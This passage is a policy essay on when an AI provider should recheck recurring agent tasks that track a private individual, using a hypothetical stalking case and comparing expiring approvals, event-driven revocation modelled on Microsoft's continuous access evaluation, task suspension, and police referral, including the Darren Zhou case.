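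An AI provider can suspend a task automatically, so it needs fewer people than California does to enforce a decision, but it has much less access to the facts that should prompt one. It could lose its speed advantage if it waited for a reviewer before acting. If Dana's protective order waited three weeks for review, Sam would receive up to 21 more reports, even if the system checked the task before every run.

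## When should a task be checked again, and what should happen if it fails?

Extra checks help only when they bring new facts, so the provider has to choose when to check Sam's task again. It has several options between one check at creation and 365 a year.

### Choices between one check and constant checking

The table compares five of them. The delays follow from simple arithmetic or from how each method works, since no provider has published measurements.

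| When the provider checks again | Which change it catches | How late | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the approval expires, for example every 90 days | A break-up or court order, if the user admits it or the provider has heard of it | Up to 90 days, or longer if the user hides it | About four questions a year for every user |
| After a defined event, such as a report from the watched person | Only listed events that somebody reports | Minutes or hours after the provider learns of the event | Almost none for other users |
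| After an edit, or a second task about the same person | Escalation through the task itself | No delay, if the check comes before the new version runs | Only on users who change their tasks |
| On a random 1% of daily runs | Whatever a check at every run would catch | About 100 days on average | Three or four checks per task each year |
| More often if the task names a private individual | The same changes as other tasks, but sooner | Depends on the interval | On relatives and victims as well as stalkers |

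Random sampling is too slow to protect Dana. If the provider checked a random 1% of daily runs, about one task in 40 would go a whole year without a check. But sampling gives the provider a fair estimate of how many approved tasks have since become harmful, including through kinds of misuse that its other rules miss. The provider needs that estimate to decide whether those rules work.

A provider could check tasks about private individuals more often without adding checks to reminders and news digests, but it would first have to determine who counts as private.

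A check after an edit is the easiest to justify, because the provider already has the evidence and the user is present to explain the change. *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents*, from the workplace software company ServiceNow, describes a related safeguard based on frequency, which disables an AI agent when the same records repeatedly trigger it. The default threshold is more than five starts per record in 24 hours, on at least 25 records, for three days in a row.

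ServiceNow built this to prevent wasted spending, and it would not stop Sam. If Dana's profile counted as one record, an hourly task would exceed the limit of five every day but never reach 25 records. A version meant to catch stalking would have to respond to close attention to one person.

### Approvals that expire

An expiry date works even if nobody reports anything, because the task ends unless the provider renews it. How much this helps depends on the renewal check. Let T be the time between renewals and q the chance that a renewal check catches a task that has become harmful. If the change is equally likely at any time and each renewal has the same independent chance of success, the average delay is:

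T(1/q − 1/2)

With renewals every 90 days, the delay is 45 days if every check succeeds, 135 days if half succeed and 405 days if one in five succeeds. Renewing every 30 days cuts each figure to a third.

In practice, the chances at each renewal are probably not independent. If Sam hides the break-up at one renewal, Sam will probably hide it at the next, so shorter intervals would mostly produce more false answers.

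Expiry works best on tasks that users no longer care about. Sam might have forgotten the morning report by the time Dana leaves. If Sam ignores the renewal question, the task ends without anyone having to decide whether Sam is dangerous. The same rule could silently end a task that warns a victim, so the provider should ask about renewal well before the expiry date and tell the user clearly when a task has ended.

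OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, already requires time limits in principle for agents that act with some independence. The user and the assistant have to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which sets out what the assistant may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it has to ask. Every scope "must include a shutdown timer" (edition of 27 October 2025), and when the time is up, the assistant has to stop acting until somebody confirms a new scope. OpenAI suggests recording the limit in a field called "latest_time", next to fields for the permitted tools and the maximum cost.

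The rule sets no maximum length, so a ten-year timer would satisfy it. OpenAI's example is a business trip that the assistant has to finish booking within 24 hours, which is very different from a report that could run for years. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

The original user or developer, in this case Sam, must approve the new scope. OpenAI wrote this rule to prevent misunderstandings between a user and an assistant, and warns that too many confirmations could train users to approve everything. To protect Dana, the provider would have to decide for itself at each renewal, using Sam's answer as one piece of evidence.

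### Microsoft's event-driven design

Microsoft had to choose how long an access token should last. The token lets an app such as Outlook open a user's mailbox without a new login. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* gives the default lifetime as one hour. If the user's employer disables the account during that hour, the token keeps working until it expires. The app then has to request another from Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, which can refuse. Microsoft's guide to Azure DevOps, a service for software teams, warns that the service may take up to an hour to detect a deleted account.

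The obvious remedy is a shorter lifetime. Microsoft tried this "blunt object" approach and found that it made its services less reliable and more annoying to use without eliminating the risk. It turned instead to continuous access evaluation, which Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) dates to a public preview in October 2020 and a general release in January 2022. The process has four steps:

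1. Outlook receives a token that can last up to 28 hours.
2. An administrator revokes the user's access, and Entra immediately sends this news to the mail service.
3. Outlook presents its token, which has not expired. The mail service looks for any revocation that applies to the user.
4. The mail service finds one, rejects the token and sends Outlook back to Entra, which reassesses all the conditions.

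Five events can trigger a revocation: deleting or disabling the account, changing or resetting the password, turning on multifactor authentication, explicitly revoking the user's sessions, and Entra detecting a high risk that an intruder is using the account. Microsoft aims to respond in near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. A change in the user's network address can take effect at once.

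Microsoft checks apps with 28-hour tokens less often than apps with one-hour tokens, but reacts faster to listed events. An app with one-hour tokens may need 24 a day, while one with 28-hour tokens needs fewer than one. The longest expected delay after a listed event falls from an hour to 15 minutes. In its guide to Power Platform, a set of tools for building business apps, Microsoft adds that fewer renewals make the service more resilient.

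The design has gaps. Changes to an organisation's access policies or groups can take up to a day to reach every service, although Microsoft has cut this to two hours in some cases. Guest accounts do not get immediate revocation, and some combinations of apps do not support the system. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) warns that longer token lifetimes "aren't necessarily good". If a revocation never reaches a service, a long-lived token keeps granting access for longer.

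#### The same design for a task that watches a person

An AI provider could treat the approval of Sam's task as a long-lived token. Before every run, the system would check whether the approval had been revoked. This takes a fraction of a second, needs no language model and does not involve reading Dana's posts. The provider would fully reassess the task only after an event on its list, such as a court order, a report from Dana, a threat by Sam or an edit to the task. The approval would still have an expiry date, in case the provider never heard about such an event. Microsoft's 28-hour limit serves the same purpose.

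Rechecking a task after an event is hard because the provider may not learn that the event has happened. An employer knows when it has dismissed someone and can tell Entra directly, but nobody has a duty to tell an AI provider that Dana has left Sam. The provider needs a reporting form for people like Dana, and staff who know to check existing tasks when a report arrives. Without these, an event-driven policy does no more than set an expiry date.

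### What to do when a task fails

The mildest response is to narrow the task. The provider could keep a daily schedule when Sam asks for an hourly one, or leave workplaces and addresses out of the reports. Narrowing is appropriate when the evidence is weak, because it does the user little harm if the concern is mistaken. It is not enough when there is a protective order, since Sam should get no reports about Dana at all.

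Pausing the task and asking the user works when the answer could settle the matter. A worried relative can say that Dana still hasn't called. Sam can lie, but the task stays off until Sam answers, and the provider then has the answer on record. A pause needs a clear notice and a deadline.

The provider should stop the task if there is an order that protects Dana from Sam, or strong evidence of stalking. It also has to record the decision in a note that links Sam's account to Dana, because Sam could otherwise create the same task again a minute later. The note is sensitive, so it should contain little more than the two identities and the date.

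Human review suits cases where the evidence conflicts, such as when two people each claim to fear the other. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Automated systems flag conversations or accounts, and trained staff read them in context, including the user's behaviour over time. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. If the evidence suggests danger to Dana, the provider should suspend Sam's task while it waits for the reviewer.

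Closing the account is much more severe. Sam would lose help with work, health and perhaps the court case, so a provider should reserve closure for threats, repeated attempts to watch Dana or similar conduct. OpenAI says it may also ban a user's other accounts and take steps to stop the user from opening new ones, but it allows appeals.

Closing an account does not stop its owner from harming someone afterwards. Eleftheria Online's *Οι «εξομολογήσεις» μας στα chatbots δεν είναι τόσο ιδιωτικές όσο νομίζουμε*, a Greek report on a Washington Post analysis, cites the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account for breaking its rules but had not alerted the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting them.

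### When a provider goes to the police

OpenAI's public wording on notifying the police has become firmer. In an earlier statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said that it "may refer" an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police after human review. In April 2026 it said that it does notify them when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk to others, even if the user has not spelled out the target, means and timing of an attack.

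In May 2026, OpenAI reported Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, to the FBI. NDTV's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Analyst Told ChatGPT He Wanted To Kill His Ex-Girlfriend* says he began discussing his former girlfriend with ChatGPT in March, after their six-month relationship ended. He described plans to kill her, and by May his alleged targets included her family. He also kept contacting her from new numbers after she blocked him.

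The FBI gave the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office two months of Zhou's chat records six days before his arrest. Deputies checked on the woman, who had kept screenshots of the messages he sent her. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports that detectives compared the chat records with the screenshots and found details unique to Zhou. They arrested him on 29 May, according to *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* (IBTimes UK).

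On 13 August Zhou pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill or injure, and unlawful use of a communications device. The judge withheld a formal conviction and sentenced him to eight years of probation, two of them with a GPS ankle monitor. He may not contact the woman or possess weapons. She had agreed to the terms.

The referral probably helped to protect her, but it took time. IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'* dates Zhou's threats to March and quotes one to kill her "by the end of this month". If he wrote those words in March, his deadline passed more than seven weeks before the sheriff's office received the records. None of these press reports gives the date when OpenAI's systems first flagged him, so it is unclear whether the delay came from detection, review or the FBI.

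The records contained Zhou's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, so they do not show whether ChatGPT discouraged him. Zhou had claimed to own guns, but his lawyer later denied that he owned any. A provider usually can't tell from a conversation whether such a claim is true, but the police can investigate it.

Zhou's case is a poor model for most tasks like Sam's, because Zhou stated his intentions repeatedly and in detail. The instruction "Report anything new" contains no threat, and even a protective order doesn't prove that an attack is imminent. Under OpenAI's stated threshold, Sam's task alone would not justify a call to the police. The task would matter much more if Sam had also threatened Dana in a conversation, since it might then be supplying the times and places for an attack.

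Referral can also harm innocent people. Futurism raised the problem of swatting, in which someone makes violent threats in another person's name so that armed police raid that person's home. An abuser with access to a victim's account could do the same. A reviewer should therefore consider who was using the account as well as the content of the messages.

### What to tell Sam

After the provider stops Sam's task, Sam will probably ask why. If the provider says that Dana sent a court order, Sam learns that Dana knew about the task and reported it. Zhou's former girlfriend broke up with him by phone because she feared how he would react, and at first she did not report his messages. People in her position will be even less likely to report if the provider identifies them to the person they fear.

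But if the provider gives no reason, an innocent user doesn't know what to dispute in an appeal. The worried relative might be able to resolve the concern in one sentence if told what it was. A user who gets no explanation may also assume the product is broken and set up the task again.

As a compromise, the provider could send the same notice whenever it stops a task of this kind. The notice would say that the task follows a private individual, that the provider can no longer run it, and that the user may ask for a review. Suppose that each month the provider stops 20 such tasks for routine reasons, such as expiry or a change in its rules, and one because of a report. Given only the notice, a user would have a 1 in 21 chance of having been reported.

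If the notice arrives two days after an argument with Dana, Sam may correctly guess why it was sent, whatever it says. The provider could wait for the next renewal and let the task expire like any other, but under a 90-day rule Sam might receive dozens more reports in the meantime. The provider could shorten the wait by narrowing the task straight away and ending it later. If Dana is in danger, the provider should stop the task at once, after first asking Dana, if possible, whether the timing creates a risk.

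If a protective order has been served, the provider can cite it, because Sam already has the papers and knows that Dana went to court. The provider should not say who supplied its copy. An unverified complaint is harder, because Dana has the most to lose from disclosure and Sam has the strongest claim to hear the accusation, since it may be false. The provider can limit the harm from a mistake by pausing or narrowing the task while a reviewer hears Sam's explanation.

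The provider should not invent a technical fault. If it did, Sam would reasonably try again, and customer support would have to repeat the lie or reveal the truth. A short notice can leave out the source and still be honest.

Sam's appeal would still be weaker than one in court, because Sam could not challenge evidence that the provider kept secret. A reviewer who had no part in the original decision could partly make up for this, for example by looking for signs that Dana's report was malicious. Reinstatement also needs care, as *Doe v. OpenAI* illustrates.

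### Sam's task over twelve months

Suppose Sam creates the daily task on day 1, while Sam and Dana are still a couple and Dana doesn't mind. Dana leaves on day 75 (month 3, counting 30 days to a month). On day 135 (month 5), Sam changes the schedule to hourly. On day 165 (month 6), a court issues a protective order against Sam and serves it the same day.

Three providers handle the task differently:

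- **Creation only:** the provider checks the task on day 1 and never again, even after an edit.
- **Every run:** the provider also checks the current task, its history and any outside facts it has received before each run, but asks Sam no further questions.
- **Event-driven with expiry:** the provider checks after edits, reports and court orders. Each approval lasts 90 days, so Sam also has to answer questions before the runs on days 91, 181 and 271.

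| Event | Creation only | Every run | Event-driven with expiry | What the provider must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana leaves (day 75) | Never acts | Acts at the next run after it learns of the break-up | Acts when someone reports the break-up, or on day 91 if Sam admits it | That the relationship has ended |
| Sam asks for hourly runs (day 135) | Never acts | Acts before the first hourly run | Acts when Sam makes the edit | The old schedule and the new one |
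| The court issues the order (day 165) | Never acts | Acts at the next run after it receives the order | Acts when it receives the order, or on day 181 if Sam admits it | That the order is in force and protects Dana from Sam |

How much this helps Dana depends on what each provider learns. The next table shows the number of runs from the day Dana leaves until day 360, assuming that both providers with later checks refuse the hourly schedule but keep the daily one, and stop the task as soon as they learn of the break-up or the order.

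| What happens | Creation only | Every run | Event-driven with expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reports anything, and Sam hides the truth at each renewal | 5,484 | 286 | 286 |
| Sam admits the break-up at the first renewal | 5,484 | 286 | 16 |
| Sam hides the break-up, but Dana sends the order on day 165, before that day's run | 5,484 | 90 | 90 |

In the first case, both later policies prevent about 95% of the runs by refusing Sam's edit. But Sam still gets a report every morning about someone who has left and obtained a court order, because neither policy provides a way to detect either change.

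The event-driven policy does better in the second case only because it includes a question, so a provider that checked every run could get the same result by adding one. The two policies do equally well in the third case because both act on Dana's order before the next run.

The policies differ more in how many full assessments they require. If nobody reports anything, the every-run policy requires 361 in the year, including the one at creation. The event-driven policy requires five: one at creation, one after the edit and three at renewals. If errors are independent and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, a harmless task with the same history would have a 30% chance of at least one false alarm under the every-run policy and a 0.5% chance under the event-driven policy.

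One clear advantage of the every-run policy is that it can keep a finding such as Dana's new street out of that morning's report. The event-driven policy would let it through unless the provider counted finding an address as an event. A simple filter for addresses and workplaces before each alert would catch many of these findings without a full assessment every morning.
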